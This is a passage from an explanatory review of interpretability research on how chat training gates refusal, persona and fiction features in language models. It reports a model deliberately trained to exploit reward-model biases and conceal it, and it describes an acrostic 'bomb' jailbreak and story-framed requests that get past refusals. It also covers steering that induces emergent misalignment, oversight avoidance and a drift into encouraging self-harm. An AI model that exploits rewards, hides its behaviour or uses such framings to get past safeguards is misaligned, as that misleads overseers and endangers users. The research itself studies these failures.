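3. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates features for known entities and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" and unfamiliar-name features.
4. If nothing suppresses the "can't answer" features, they raise the probability of "I", the first word of "I apologize".

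*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* then changes each group of features in turn. The results below come from its intervention figures, and strengths are multiples of the features' reference activation.

| Name in question | Change | Most likely start of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | Refusal, 99.7% |
| Batkin | "Can't answer" at −10 | Chess, 39% |
| Batkin | "Known answer" at +5 | Chess, 51%; refusal, 9% |
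| Batkin | "Unknown name" at −20 | Chess, 88% |
| Jordan | None | Basketball, 99.9% |
| Jordan | "Can't answer" at +20 | Refusal, 54%; basketball, 34% |
| Jordan | "Known answer" at −20 | Words such as "Hypothetical", 91% |
| Jordan | "Unknown name" at +20 | Basketball, 99% |

All but the last result fit the circuit. Turning up the unknown-name features didn't produce a refusal for Jordan at any strength below the point where it broke the model. The researchers say the high strengths they needed suggest that the circuit explains only part of the behavior.

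None of these interventions targeted the chat-format features. The evidence for a link between chat format and "can't answer" therefore comes from the attribution graph and from the contrast between the two Batkin prompts, which also differ in wording.

If the link is real, the chat-format features look like a driver at first, because they give the "can't answer" features a push in every chat. They become a gate at the next step, because the strength of a "can't answer" feature can't fall below zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chat format adds 3 to its input, an unfamiliar name adds 1, and a familiar name subtracts 5:

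| Setting | Unfamiliar name | Familiar name |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3 + 1 = 4 | 3 − 5 = −2, so 0 |
| Ordinary text | 1 | −5, so 0 |

The chat format raises the feature's strength by 3 for unfamiliar names and not at all for familiar ones. This difference arises only because a stronger signal completely cancels the format's constant positive input when the name is familiar.

The same circuit may explain some false answers. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. The known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model refuse. The model refused when asked about Josh Batson, one of the study's less famous authors, but it invented a book by him when the known-answer features were set to 15 times their reference strength.

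### Refusals that stop after the first words

The percentages for Batkin and Jordan describe only how an answer begins, which can be misleading. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied questions that Qwen3-1.7B either declined to answer or answered wrongly. The SAE split the direction for declining into features for a standard refusal opening, apology, officialese and hedging, so this kind of refusal is partly a matter of register. For all 30 wrong answers, pushing the model along the opening feature alone changed the most likely first word to the start of a refusal.

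However, pushing the model in this way produced a complete refusal only about a third of the time. In the other cases, the model started to refuse and then went back to answering. Kazei got the same rate by making the answer start with the refusal opening, without changing any activations. In Gemma 2 2B, a very strong push produced complete refusals 87% of the time, but gentler pushes did so only 30–40% of the time.

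Steering Qwen in the opposite direction turned most refusals into made-up answers and left correct answers intact. This suggests that the feature drives the opening phrase of a refusal, and that something else makes the model follow through. Haiku is a much larger model and may complete more of the refusals it starts, but the 54% chance that it starts to refuse a question about Michael Jordan isn't necessarily the chance that it refuses.

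### Harmful requests

Haiku will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but not with both, because mixing them produces a toxic gas. Lindsey and colleagues traced the refusal to features for the danger of mixing the two and features for the Human/Assistant format. Both sets activate a group of "harmful request" features, which activate features for refusing, and these promote the word "I".

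Researchers found two kinds of harm feature. Some represent particular dangers, such as assassination or blackmail, and fire mostly in ordinary text. Others, called "harmful request" features, fire on many kinds of improper request, typically in a Human/Assistant transcript, and draw on the features for particular dangers. Dictionaries trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. The researchers infer that the model learns about separate dangers in pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connects them to a general feature for harmful requests. This is plausible, but a dictionary can also lack refusal features because its training text contained few refusals.

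*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports what happened when the researchers suppressed each group:

| Suppressed features | Response to the bleach-and-ammonia request |
|---|---|
| Danger of mixing the two | Writes the advertisement, with a warning later on |
| Harmful request | Writes something closer to a public safety notice |
| Human/Assistant format | Gives an immediate warning instead of refusing |

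The last result suggests that a refusal requires both the chat-format features and a dangerous request. With the features intact, the model refuses the dangerous advertisement but writes the harmless ones. With them suppressed, it no longer refuses the dangerous one but still warns about the gas, so the features affect whether it expresses caution as a refusal or as a warning. This is because, as the graph shows, the assistant and refusal features normally suppress the features for warning the user.

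This evidence comes from a single prompt, and the researchers set the features to −2 or −3 times their normal strength, which goes further than switching them off. Running the same intervention on a few hundred dangerous and harmless requests would give a refusal rate for each type and much stronger evidence.

A jailbreak (a prompt meant to bypass a model's refusals) shows that the harmful-request features depend on more than topic. The prompt hid the word "bomb" in the initials of a phrase and asked how to make a bomb. Haiku spelled out the word and began giving instructions before refusing in the next sentence. Features for bombs were active as soon as the word appeared, but the harmful-request features mostly weren't. When the researchers turned on a feature for making a bomb at that point, the harmful-request features fired and the model could refuse immediately. Turning on features for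 the word "bomb" raised the chance of refusal to at most 6%.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) uses SAEs to look for refusal features at the token just before the assistant's reply. It compares harmful prompts the model refused with harmless ones it answered, and separates features shared by all kinds of refusal from features specific to one kind. Leaving out the model's mistakes makes the comparison cleaner, but harm and refusal then always occur together, so a feature that fires only on the refused prompts could be detecting either one. The comparison is therefore best for finding candidates to test.

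### A concept that fires in every chat

The clearest example of fine-tuning tying a concept to the chat setting comes from a model that researchers deliberately misaligned. Reward models, which score answers during training, may have biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Marks and colleagues trained a model on fictional documents describing a list of such biases, then trained it to exploit some of them and keep quiet about it. The model also began to exploit others on the list without being trained to.

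Lindsey and colleagues trained a transcoder with 10 million features on this model, using only pretraining text and the fictional documents. In that text, one feature fired almost exclusively on discussions of the biases. They gave the model 100 short questions and statements as chats, and the feature fired in all 100. When they removed the Human/Assistant format from the same texts, it fired in only one, a request for a poem, and one of the biases concerns poems. Five related features each fired in 19% to 100% of the chats and in at most 3% of the plain texts.

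A feature that fires in every chat could be a mere label for the format, so the researchers suppressed the bias features in three situations where the model showed a bias:

- **Poems.** The model often added a rhyme about the poem it had just written. Suppressing the features cut the probability of starting one from about 48% to 12%.
- **Law schools.** After listing law schools, the model told the user to call the emergency services in 42% of 50 samples and to vote in 56%. Suppression reduced these to 6% and 0%.
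- **Soup.** Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Suppression changed this to "vegetables".

These features seem to act as gates as well as labels, because they are active in all chats but produce a different oddity depending on the topic. In the graph for the poem, they act jointly with poetry features.

In the soup case, chocolate was one of the biases the model had practised, but most of the push towards it came from other features, such as one for herbs, that are also active in recipes without chocolate. Training had apparently made ordinary recipe features promote the word "chocolate". The bias features contributed only weakly, yet steering them was enough to change the answer, so steering alone would have exaggerated how much the answer normally depends on them.

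### A preschooler's square roots

A system prompt, the instructions that precede a chat, can also give the model a role. In Anthropic's informal research notes, *Circuits Updates* (August 2025), a researcher told Haiku in its system prompt that it was a preschool student, then asked for the square root of 27. Haiku said it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. It correctly answered 3√3 when the system prompt described a graduate student or when there was no system prompt.

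The attribution graph runs from "preschool student" to features for young children, then to features for a child speaking and for an assistant playing a role, which make the output "I don't know" more likely. When the researcher steered the child-speaking feature at three times its strength throughout a prompt asking the model's age, Haiku's output was "I'm 5 years old!" instead of its usual statement that it is an AI.

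Another feature, for problems that are hard to solve, is active for the square root of 27 whether the model is playing a preschooler or a graduate student, but the model says "I don't know" only as the preschooler. For the square root of 25, the feature is inactive and the model answers even as the preschooler. When the researcher turned the feature on for that question, the model became more likely to refuse as the preschooler. The persona therefore gates the effect of difficulty, which matters much more when the model is playing a child.

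The researcher steered the child-speaking feature on the question about age, where it drives the child's voice, but did not intervene on the persona features for the hard question, the square root of 27. Suppressing the child-speaking feature there would show whether the system prompt works through it or through other features. The case also rests on one graph, and Anthropic asks readers to treat these updates like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

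### "Refuse and redirect"

Anthropic's November 2025 *Circuits Updates* provides the strongest evidence of a gate. The researchers wrote 129 two-choice questions, all of which Haiku answered correctly. When they added a sentence in which the user stated a harmful purpose, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance.

The model still represented the right answer, since a feature for correct answers was more active on the right option than on the wrong one in about 93% of cases. But the attention heads that normally pick out the right option no longer attended to it reliably. The researchers traced this to a feature they call "refuse and redirect", which fires when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. Steering the feature negatively restored accuracy to 93%, as did steering only its input to a subset of middle-layer attention heads.

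The refuse-and-redirect feature contributes to the query that an attention head compares with the keys of earlier positions, and features for detecting harm contribute to those keys. If their strengths are f and h, together they add

$$f \times h \times s$$

to a head's attention score, where s depends on the model's weights. For this pair, s was negative and 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. If h is zero, changing f does nothing by this route. Multiplying the two strengths is about as direct a form of gating as a model can have. Between refuse-and-redirect and the feature for correct answers, the interaction was negligible.

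The behavioural evidence is less complete than the evidence for the mechanism. Accuracy on harmless questions was already 100%, so negative steering couldn't improve it. Turning the feature up on harmless questions would be more informative, since a pure gate should leave accuracy unchanged. Unexpectedly, suppressing the harm feature on the correct option didn't reliably restore accuracy, though turning it up on the incorrect option raised accuracy to 81%. Anthropic suggests that several features may jointly detect harm.

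The base model scored 100% even with the harmful sentences, so chat training either created the mechanism or applied an existing one to a new situation.

### What chat training adds

A crosscoder is a variant of the SAE that can help find what chat training changed. It encodes the activations of a base model and its chat version together, giving each feature one strength but two directions, one per model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained crosscoders on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and scored each feature by comparing the lengths of its two directions:

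$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{\|\mathbf{d}^{\text{chat}}\|-\|\mathbf{d}^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|\mathbf{d}^{\text{chat}}\|,\|\mathbf{d}^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

A feature whose base and chat directions have equal length scores 0.5, and one whose base direction has zero length scores 1. A feature counts as chat-only if it scores at least 0.9.

With the usual sparsity penalty, most of the 3,176 features that looked chat-only weren't. The penalty can shrink a direction to zero even though the base model uses it a little, or the base model may express the same concept through other features. The researchers therefore trained a second crosscoder that keeps only the strongest activations in each batch and doesn't penalise length. Its chat-only features mostly passed their checks. Some concern refusal, while others respond to false statements or personal questions:

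- One fires on requests for harmful instructions.
- Another fires on "I really don't like french people!" but not on a question about building a bomb.
- A third fires when the user says something false.
- A fourth has a strength of 57 for "When were you scared?" but only 16 for "When are people scared?"

To test whether such features matter, the researchers added the contributions of a set of features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured how far the resulting predictions were from the normal chat model's. Near the start of a response, the most chat-specific half of 3,176 features closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. This shows that the features matter as a group, but not how any one of them affects refusal. It is still unknown, for example, whether the feature labeled for remarks about French people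 plays a role in refusal.

About 40% of the chat-only features fire mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Copying the chat model's activations at those markers alone closed the gap about as well as the more chat-specific half of the features did. Haiku's harmful-request features often fire on the line breaks just before the assistant's turn, and GPT-4o's "explanatory content" feature peaks at the start of that turn. A test that ablates a chat feature only on the words of a request could therefore miss most of the feature's effect.

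Crosscoders can also compare unrelated models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) finds a Qwen-specific feature that controls censorship and alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives, and a Llama-specific feature for American exceptionalism. These features are evidence of differences between chat models, but they don't show what either model gained from chat training.

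### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) finds a single direction for the assistant persona without using an SAE. The researchers prompted Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 characters, such as an editor and a ghost, and averaged the activations for each character. The axis is the average for the default assistant minus the average for the other characters. It closely matches the direction along which the characters' activations vary most. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, base models have a similar axis, where it is associated with therapists, consultants and coaches.

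Steering the models away from the assistant made them more likely to take on the identities that prompts gave them, and some invented human life stories. This resembles Sonnet's claim to be a person and makes that single result more believable, although the directions and models differ. The axis acts as a gate for role-play, because steering along it changed how strongly a role in the prompt affected the answer. At high strengths, the same axis sometimes acted like a driver, with the models producing mystical, poetic prose whatever the prompt.

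The axis also affects refusal. In a test with 1,100 jailbreak attempts, steering towards the assistant significantly reduced harmful responses. Constant steering may harm a model's abilities, so the researchers also tried limiting activations only when they moved outside the range typical of an assistant. This cut harmful responses by about half without lowering scores on tests of ability. Those tests don't measure whether the model refused more harmless requests, as it would if the axis drove refusal.

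The models' position on the axis also changed in simulations of ordinary use. They stayed close to the assistant during coding but drifted away from it during therapy-like talks and discussions of their own nature. In one conversation, Llama drifted into the role of a user's romantic companion and then encouraged the user's thoughts of self-harm. Limiting the model's activations in a rerun of the conversation prevented this. Unlike the Haiku circuits, the axis can't show which features produce the change. But it has been useful across three models and thousands of conversations, while most of the feature-level results here come from a handful of prompts.

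## Fiction and narrative features

Developers train chat assistants not to invent events or lie, but both are normal in fiction. Turning up a fiction feature during an ordinary chat might therefore make a model less truthful or less careful about harm. The best evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who looked for the features that made GPT-4o malicious after fine-tuning on bad advice. Several of the ten features they settled on respond to stories.

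### From 2.1 million features to ten

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on nine datasets, eight of obviously wrong advice in fields such as health and personal finance, and one of insecure code. They then narrowed down the features in three steps:

1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that might elicit misaligned answers, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen. The top 1,000 went forward.
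2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these at a single strength, 0.4 times the typical size of an activation vector, and kept the 40 features that produced the most misalignment.
3. They steered with each of the 40 at strengths from 0.05 to 0.75, and used the highest strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

The table shows the ten features with the strongest effects. Each feature's number is its rank from the first step. The last column gives its rank when the researchers measured the rise on examples from the fine-tuning datasets instead of on the 44 prompts.

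| Feature | Published label | Text that activates it | Rank on fine-tuning examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| #10 | Toxic persona | Toxic speech, dysfunctional relationships | 58 |
| #89 | Sarcastic advice | Satire that recommends reckless schemes | 73 |
| #31 | Sarcasm/satire | Sarcastic reported speech | 45 |
| #55 | Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic fan fiction, comic questions and answers | 47 |
| #340 | "What not to do" | Sarcastic reversals of common sense | 795 |
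| #274 | Conflict in fiction | Fan fiction from many franchises | below 1,000 |
| #401 | Misc. fiction/narration | Text of mixed genres | 573 |
| #249 | Understatement | Stories that play down important events | 322 |
| #269 | Scathing review | Snarky reviews of entertainment and experiences | 316 |
| #573 | First-person narrative | Reflective first-person prose and dialogue | below 1,000 |

Many of these ten appear to be context features. Wang and colleagues also found features that became less active after the same fine-tuning, mostly features for explanation and advice.

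The misalignment score used for this selection leaves out some behaviour that matters for fiction. A grader model rated each answer from 1 to 5 for malice, and ratings of 4 and 5 counted as misaligned. The researchers discarded refusals and answers that were garbled, off-topic, or obviously satirical, and sampled replacements. The score therefore can't show whether a feature changes how often the model refuses or writes obvious satire.

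### Fiction with and without an attitude

Three of the ten features, #274, #401 and #573, seem to represent plain kinds of narrative. Others combine narrative with a character or an attitude. The toxic persona feature fires most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters, and #55 fires on sarcastic remarks by fictional characters. In real chats, #31 and #55 are most active when a user tells the assistant to be sarcastic, which is why Wang and colleagues call them persona features.

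The distinction isn't sharp. If #274 fed straight into GPT-4o's output, the words it would promote most would include "punish" and "sinister", so "conflict in fiction" is hardly neutral. The label for #401 may be loose, since the description of its top texts mentions only a mixture of genres.

The three plain features don't share a direction for fiction either. The cosine similarity between #274 and #573 is 0.11, and #401 has a similarity of at most 0.05 with any of the other nine. By comparison, the two sarcasm features, #31 and #55, have a similarity of 0.33. Steering one of the plain features therefore doesn't amplify "fiction" as a whole.

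The plain features also seem less closely tied to bad advice. On examples from the fine-tuning datasets, the toxic persona and the three main sarcasm features all rank in the top 75, while #274 and #573 fall outside the top 1,000. Wang and colleagues found that steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona makes it better at predicting the bad advice in those datasets, so training on that advice rewards the model for activating the feature more strongly. They didn't report the same check for the plain fiction features.

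### Which norms the features affect

To see whether different features cause different kinds of misbehaviour, Wang and colleagues used a broader set of 179 prompts covering several categories. Their figure gives these rates for the features most relevant to fiction:

| GPT-4o steered with | Overall misalignment | Invented facts | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 10% |
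| Plain narrative features (#274, #401, #573) | 6–9% | 28–41% | 10–11% |
| Sarcasm in fiction (#55) | 23% | 71% | 22% |

The plain features made GPT-4o invent facts often, but it refused harmful requests about as often as before. This fits the norms of fiction fairly well. A storyteller may invent a bridge collapse and its death toll, but telling stories doesn't require helping a reader commit a crime. Sarcastic fiction affected both behaviours, perhaps because a sarcastic character has an attitude towards the person asking as well as towards the facts.

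Compliance started at 10% and more than doubled with #55, so the test could detect an effect on refusals. The plain features left the refusal rate unchanged, but they increased flaws in code and attempts to avoid oversight.

Features that represent characters also differ in their effects. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend illegal acts more often without making it less accurate, while steering with the sarcasm/satire feature (#31) did reduce its accuracy. In a separate experiment with models trained to cheat on programming tasks, one feature activated on conversations in which one character lies to another. Steering GPT-4o with that feature made it more likely to answer confidently when a question required tools it didn't have.

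Narrative features may also be linked to the "can't answer" circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which makes the model decline questions by default unless it recognises the subject. One of Wang and colleagues' tests for invented facts uses questions about events after the model's knowledge ends, which the model should answer by admitting it doesn't know. A narrative feature could raise the rate of invention by weakening a default like Haiku's, since a narrator can make up what happens next. Nobody has checked this, and GPT-4o may not have such a circuit.

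### Limits of the steering evidence

Inventing facts may simply be the easiest of these behaviours to induce. Wang and colleagues note that hallucination increases with any amount of fine-tuning, even on harmless data, so in another comparison they subtract a harmless model's rates. If steering has a similar side effect, pushing GPT-4o in a random direction might also raise the rate of invention. The behaviour figure compares the ten features with fine-tuned models and with unsteered GPT-4o, but not with a random direction. Without that control, it's unclear how much of the 28–41% is related to fiction.

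The selection procedure also limits how far the result generalizes to other fiction features. The researchers picked the ten because they caused misalignment, out of 1,000 that had already become more active in misaligned models. A dictionary of 2.1 million features could contain hundreds that respond to romance, fairy tales or historical novels and have no effect on truthfulness.

The 44 prompts used to choose the features are questions and remarks from ordinary users, such as "hey I feel bored", and none of their eight categories is fiction. Steering on these prompts therefore only shows what a fiction feature does outside stories, where it wouldn't normally be active. To find out what it does in a story, an experimenter would have to remove the feature while GPT-4o was writing fiction and see whether the model invented less.

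The plain narrative features look like drivers of invented facts, provided that steering in a random direction doesn't have the same effect. They look like labels that don't affect whether the model refuses direct harmful requests. The evidence can't rule out a gate for either behaviour, because the researchers never compared fictional with non-fictional prompts. For example, a feature could have no effect on how the model responds to a direct request but make it more willing to comply when the same request is part of a story.

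### Removing narrative features

Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, did remove narrative features while models were writing stories, though in much smaller models. They used short passages from 18 genres, each rated from 1 to 5 on how prominent the characters are as agents, how clearly events follow one another, and how vivid the world is. A passage's narrativity is the average of the three ratings. They counted a feature as narrative if its average activation had a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with narrativity across the passages. This gave 2,529 features in Gemma 2 2B and 1,211 in Llama 3.1 8B, spread over all layers.

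Setting all these features to zero increased the models' loss more on narrative passages than on non-narrative ones. The correlation between a passage's narrativity and the increase in loss was 0.86 in Gemma and 0.84 in Llama, compared with 0.07 and 0.04 when the same number of random features were set to zero. The researchers also compared 90 pairs of stories written by Llama, one with the narrative features removed and the other with random features removed. In 78 pairs, a majority of them judged the story with random features removed to be more narrative.

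In one example, Llama was prompted to write a story about repairing a bicycle. Normally it wrote about a rider who swerved to avoid a car and hit a pothole. With only the features for agency removed, it responded to the same prompt with an explanation, writing that repairing a bicycle takes patience and starting to list the steps.

This might look like a gate, because removing the agency features lowered agency ratings much more when the prompt asked for a story than when it asked for an explanation:

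| Model | Prompt asks for | Agency rating, normal | Agency rating, features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Story | 3.80 | 1.32 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Explanation | 2.17 | 1.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Story | 4.05 | 1.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Explanation | 1.78 | 1.17 |

But the lowest possible score is 1, so the explanations' scores could not fall far. Gemma's explanations lost 1.09 of a possible 1.17 points. A feature that drives agency in every kind of text would give similar results.

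The random control is also weaker than it looks. Liu and colleagues matched the number of features but not their activation strength, and a random SAE feature is usually inactive on any given text. Removing a thousand inactive features has no effect, while the narrative features are by definition active in stories. A better control would remove features that are equally active in stories but unrelated to narrative. Many of the chosen features have labels such as "punctuation and sentence endings", so some may respond to the short sentences in stories rather than to narrative itself.

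Removing the narrative features changed truthfulness little. If these features encourage invention, removing them should make false answers less likely. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, accuracy rose relative to random removal by 2.8 points in Gemma and 2.5 in Llama, each with a margin of error of 2.2 points. On a test of whether replies stick to supplied facts, Gemma got 2.0 points worse and Llama showed no clear change. A third test showed no clear change in either model.

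These results don't contradict the ones from GPT-4o. The tests measured which of several given answers the models rated as more probable, not whether they made things up when writing their own text. The questions weren't stories, so many of the narrative features were probably not very active. The tests also didn't measure refusal, and these pretrained models lacked the chat training that teaches a model to refuse.

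### Villains in open models

In *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, Arditi and Chen (2025) partly replicated the GPT-4o work in the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They fine-tuned both models on bad medical advice and looked for features that had shifted at the last token before the assistant's reply. From the 200 that had shifted most in each model, they hand-picked ten that seemed relevant to misalignment. One of the Qwen features fires on fictional villains such as Sauron, and another on mischievous characters. A Llama feature for step-by-step instructions fires especially strongly on harmful instructions presented as a villain's monologue.

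When the researchers set all ten features to zero, the fine-tuned models gave significantly fewer misaligned answers and stayed coherent. This is better evidence than steering that the features matter at their natural strength. But some misalignment remained, and removing ten features at once can't show what the fictional-villain feature contributed. Neither list includes a plain fiction feature, but the researchers chose features that looked relevant to misalignment, so they would probably have passed over one labelled "first-person narrative".

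Vetter and colleagues extended the search to four open models and included the control missing from GPT-4o's behaviour figure. Of 126 features they selected by their labels, 25 produced misalignment when steered. In three of the models, they also steered 50 features chosen at random from those that had shifted most. The random features' highest misalignment rates averaged 0.2% or less, compared with 2.2–4.6% for the selected ones. General damage from steering therefore doesn't explain this misalignment, though the control didn't cover invented facts.

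The strongest feature, found in Gemma 3 27B, fires when users try to turn the assistant into an "evil" or uncensored character. Steering with it made the model propose cruel plans in a cynical voice. The model sometimes added that these suggestions were hypothetical, so it seems to have stayed somewhat detached from the character, as an actor would.

A model that plays a villain may still represent the villain's claims as false. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this with characters whose beliefs differ from the modern consensus, such as Aristotle, who thought that the Sun orbits the Earth. They used truth probes, which are classifiers that estimate from a model's activations whether it represents a statement as true. Prompting a model to play a character changed its statements but had little effect on the probes' estimates.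 Emergent misalignment shifted the estimates substantially across many subjects.

Plain fiction features might work like role-play, changing the model's output but not its representation of the truth. The toxic persona feature might be closer to emergent misalignment. Running truth probes while steering each kind of feature would test this by showing, for example, whether a model that invents facts under a fiction feature still represents them as false.

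### The web pages behind the features

Vetter and colleagues also looked for the kind of training text that might have produced these features. The developers haven't published the training data for the four models, so the researchers used a million web documents from an open collection, split equally among 24 topics. For each of 23 features that caused misalignment, they ranked the documents by the feature's average activation and examined the top 1,000.

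Some features responded to dark fictional characters, often on fan sites that describe them. Others responded to accounts of domination, including real people's accounts of abuse. A third group, related to sarcasm and jailbreaks, fired on blogs and opinion pieces that covered very different subjects but shared a mocking or rule-breaking tone. Villain fiction is therefore only one of several likely sources. The rankings show only that such documents activate the features now, not that they created them.

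If villain stories teach a model to be villainous, fine-tuning on them should produce misalignment. The researchers tested this in the two Gemma models and Llama, using documents that strongly activated one feature in each model. In one version, GPT-4o-mini cleaned up the human-written text while keeping its content and tone. In another, it wrote a new question and answer, using each document only as inspiration. The table shows the Gemma models' misalignment rates after fine-tuning at the same learning rate.

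| Fine-tuning data | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written documents, cleaned up | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| New questions and answers based on such documents | 6.3% | 10.4% |
| New questions and answers based on random documents | 3.8% | 4.0% |

The human-written documents also made 73% of Gemma 2's answers and 32% of Gemma 3's incoherent, so their low rates are hard to interpret. The new questions and answers worked better and caused much less incoherence. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning links the assistant's role to a character the model already represents. On that view, training on a villain's answers to a user's questions changes the assistant's norms, but training on a story about a villain does not.

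This would make the discourse setting more important than the genre. But the two datasets also differ in who wrote them, and text written by a language model may be easier for another model to learn from. A comparison with questions and answers that people wrote from the same documents would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Features in a model that writes books

*Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* starts from the view that an assistant's norms get in the way of fiction. It describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained on about 6,000 public-domain books. The researchers started from a base model because assistant training encourages honesty and direct answers, while a novelist needs unreliable narrators and characters who conceal things. In their tests, the model left an important mystery open at the end of the first chapter 32% of the time, compared with less than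 8% for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The assistants' habit of explaining things apparently carries over into their stories.

The study intervened on its SAE features but measured only their effect on the next word. For each feature, the researchers chose pairs of possible next words and checked how the model's preference between them changed. The clearest example is a feature that supports high-stakes conflict. Removing it lowered the score of "conflict" relative to "peace" by 1.42, which cut the odds of "conflict" over "peace" to about a quarter. Across 24 passages, the feature supported the expected word 79% of the time.

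Broader features had much weaker effects. A group of features for general explanatory prose about plots supported the expected word in 53% of 216 tests, barely more than chance. A feature for secrets and uncanny discoveries favoured "secret" over "ordinary" but also "romance" over "conspiracy", so its effect depended on the words being compared.

None of these tests involved a norm. The study doesn't show whether removing the conflict feature would make the model more honest or more likely to refuse, and a base model trained only to write books would be a poor subject for testing refusal. The features are good candidates for a test in which the same model writes both a novel and a factual report.

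### Requests framed as stories

People sometimes present a harmful request to an assistant as help with a story. If the assistant then complies with something it would otherwise refuse, a fiction feature could be controlling whether it refuses. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly by changing a fiction feature in such requests and measuring refusal.

In the GPT-4o study, Wang and colleagues compared the toxic persona feature's activation on jailbreaks that give the assistant a new, rule-breaking personality with its activation on other jailbreaks, which can include requests for help with fiction. The feature was much more active on the first kind, and it separated the two with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This indirectly suggests that the feature is unlikely to explain any effect of story framing, which may work through plain narrative features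 or through none of the ten.

A direct test would set the fiction feature in story-framed requests to the value it usually has in plain requests. If the model then refused harmful requests at its normal rate but still answered harmless ones, the feature would control whether story framing gets harmful requests past refusal.

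## Explanatory, question-and-answer, legal and academic prose features

Training GPT-4o on bad advice strengthened its sarcasm and narrative features and weakened its features for explanation and advice. If the strengthened features make the model malicious, the weakened ones may normally help keep it well behaved. OpenAI's December 2025 blog post *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports the effect of turning the weakened features back up.

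### Ten features that restore good behaviour

The study used the same dictionary of 2.1 million features and the same method as the work on fiction features, but selected the 1,000 features whose average activation had fallen most. Negative numbers count from the bottom of the ranking, so #-1 is the feature that fell furthest. OpenAI steered the misaligned models by increasing each feature in turn at every token, with a fixed strength of 0.4 times the median length of the activation vectors.

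These ten features were the best at restoring good behaviour:

| Feature | Published label | Text that activates it | Some words its direction promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| #-1 | Explanatory content | Instructions and consumer information | "Generally", "Suggestions", "Depends" |
| #-66 | Sad news | Notices full of grief and remorse | "tragic", "sadly", "unfortunately" |
| #-348 | Answer in Q&A (a) | Labels that identify an answer | "Answer", "reply", "Consensus" |
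| #-278 | Answer in Q&A (b) | Line breaks and the start of an answer | "Member", "Nobody" |
| #-75 | Quotes in official announcements | Quotations in news and announcements | "resilient", "neutral" |
| #-505 | Directive advice | Imperatives and strategic recommendations | "responsibly", "reasonable" |
| #-135 | Planning advice | Risk assessments, evidence-based recommendations | "reportedly", "allegedly" |
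| #-950 | Lifestyle advice | Personal views on learning and improvement | "dignity", "ethical", "realism" |
| #-860 | Supportive peer advice | Sympathetic anecdotes with tips | "Suggestions", "temporary" |
| #-249 | Formal documentation | Legal, financial and regulatory jargon | "unidentified", "packages" |

The minus signs matter. Feature #-249 (formal documentation) is unrelated to #249 (understatement), which rose after fine-tuning and can cause misalignment.

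Seven of the top ten features concern answers, explanations or advice, which makes sense for a model that OpenAI trained to answer questions helpfully. The test prompts probably contributed too. Of the 44 prompts that Wang and colleagues used to measure misalignment, 27 are about health, unethical ways to get something, dangerous activities or a user in distress. Advice is a natural response to all of these, so a feature for sensible advice could improve the score on many of them. Prompts asking for contracts or research summaries might have produced a different top ten.

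The other three features, for sad news, official quotations and formal documents, have little to do with advice. They share a sober tone, so they may work by suppressing sarcasm, but this is a guess.

All 1,000 features were steered with the same strength and only some restored good behaviour, so steering strength can't explain the result. The exact content of the feature may not matter much, though. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a similar repair in Llama 3.3 70B. Fine-tuning on risky financial advice had raised the model's misalignment rate from 0% to 40.7%, and steering it towards honesty lowered the rate again. The honesty direction didn't come from an SAE and had nothing to do with genre. If such different directions can all undo emergent misalignment, we can't infer much about what the genre itself contributes when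 a genre feature does so.

### Explanatory content or assistant persona?

Steering with feature #-1 brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models and kept incoherence below 1%. The other restoring features all made more answers incoherent.

OpenAI has used two names for this feature, and there is evidence for both. Wang and colleagues listed it as "assistant persona" in an appendix they added to their paper in August 2025, while the December post lists it as "explanatory content".

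On web pages, the feature fires most strongly on instructional and explanatory text whose tone reminded OpenAI of ChatGPT's. It looks like a genre feature, because the dictionary came from the GPT-4o base model, which already used this direction for ordinary web prose before any chat training.

In chats, the feature peaks on the last of the three tokens that open an assistant's turn, where it is more active than any other feature in the dictionary. It is also slightly active on "ChatGPT" in the system prompt and on "you" in the user's message. When GPT-4o answered the same questions once as the assistant and once as a user, #-1 ranked ninth among the features that were more active in the assistant's answers. That makes it look like a persona feature.

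The most interesting finding is that the feature peaks at the start of the turn, before the model has written any explanatory prose. The feature can't be responding to the wording of the answer at that point, so it probably represents what kind of text comes next or who is about to speak. The comparison between assistant and user is less helpful because it holds the question constant but not the style, and a model writing as a user may explain less.

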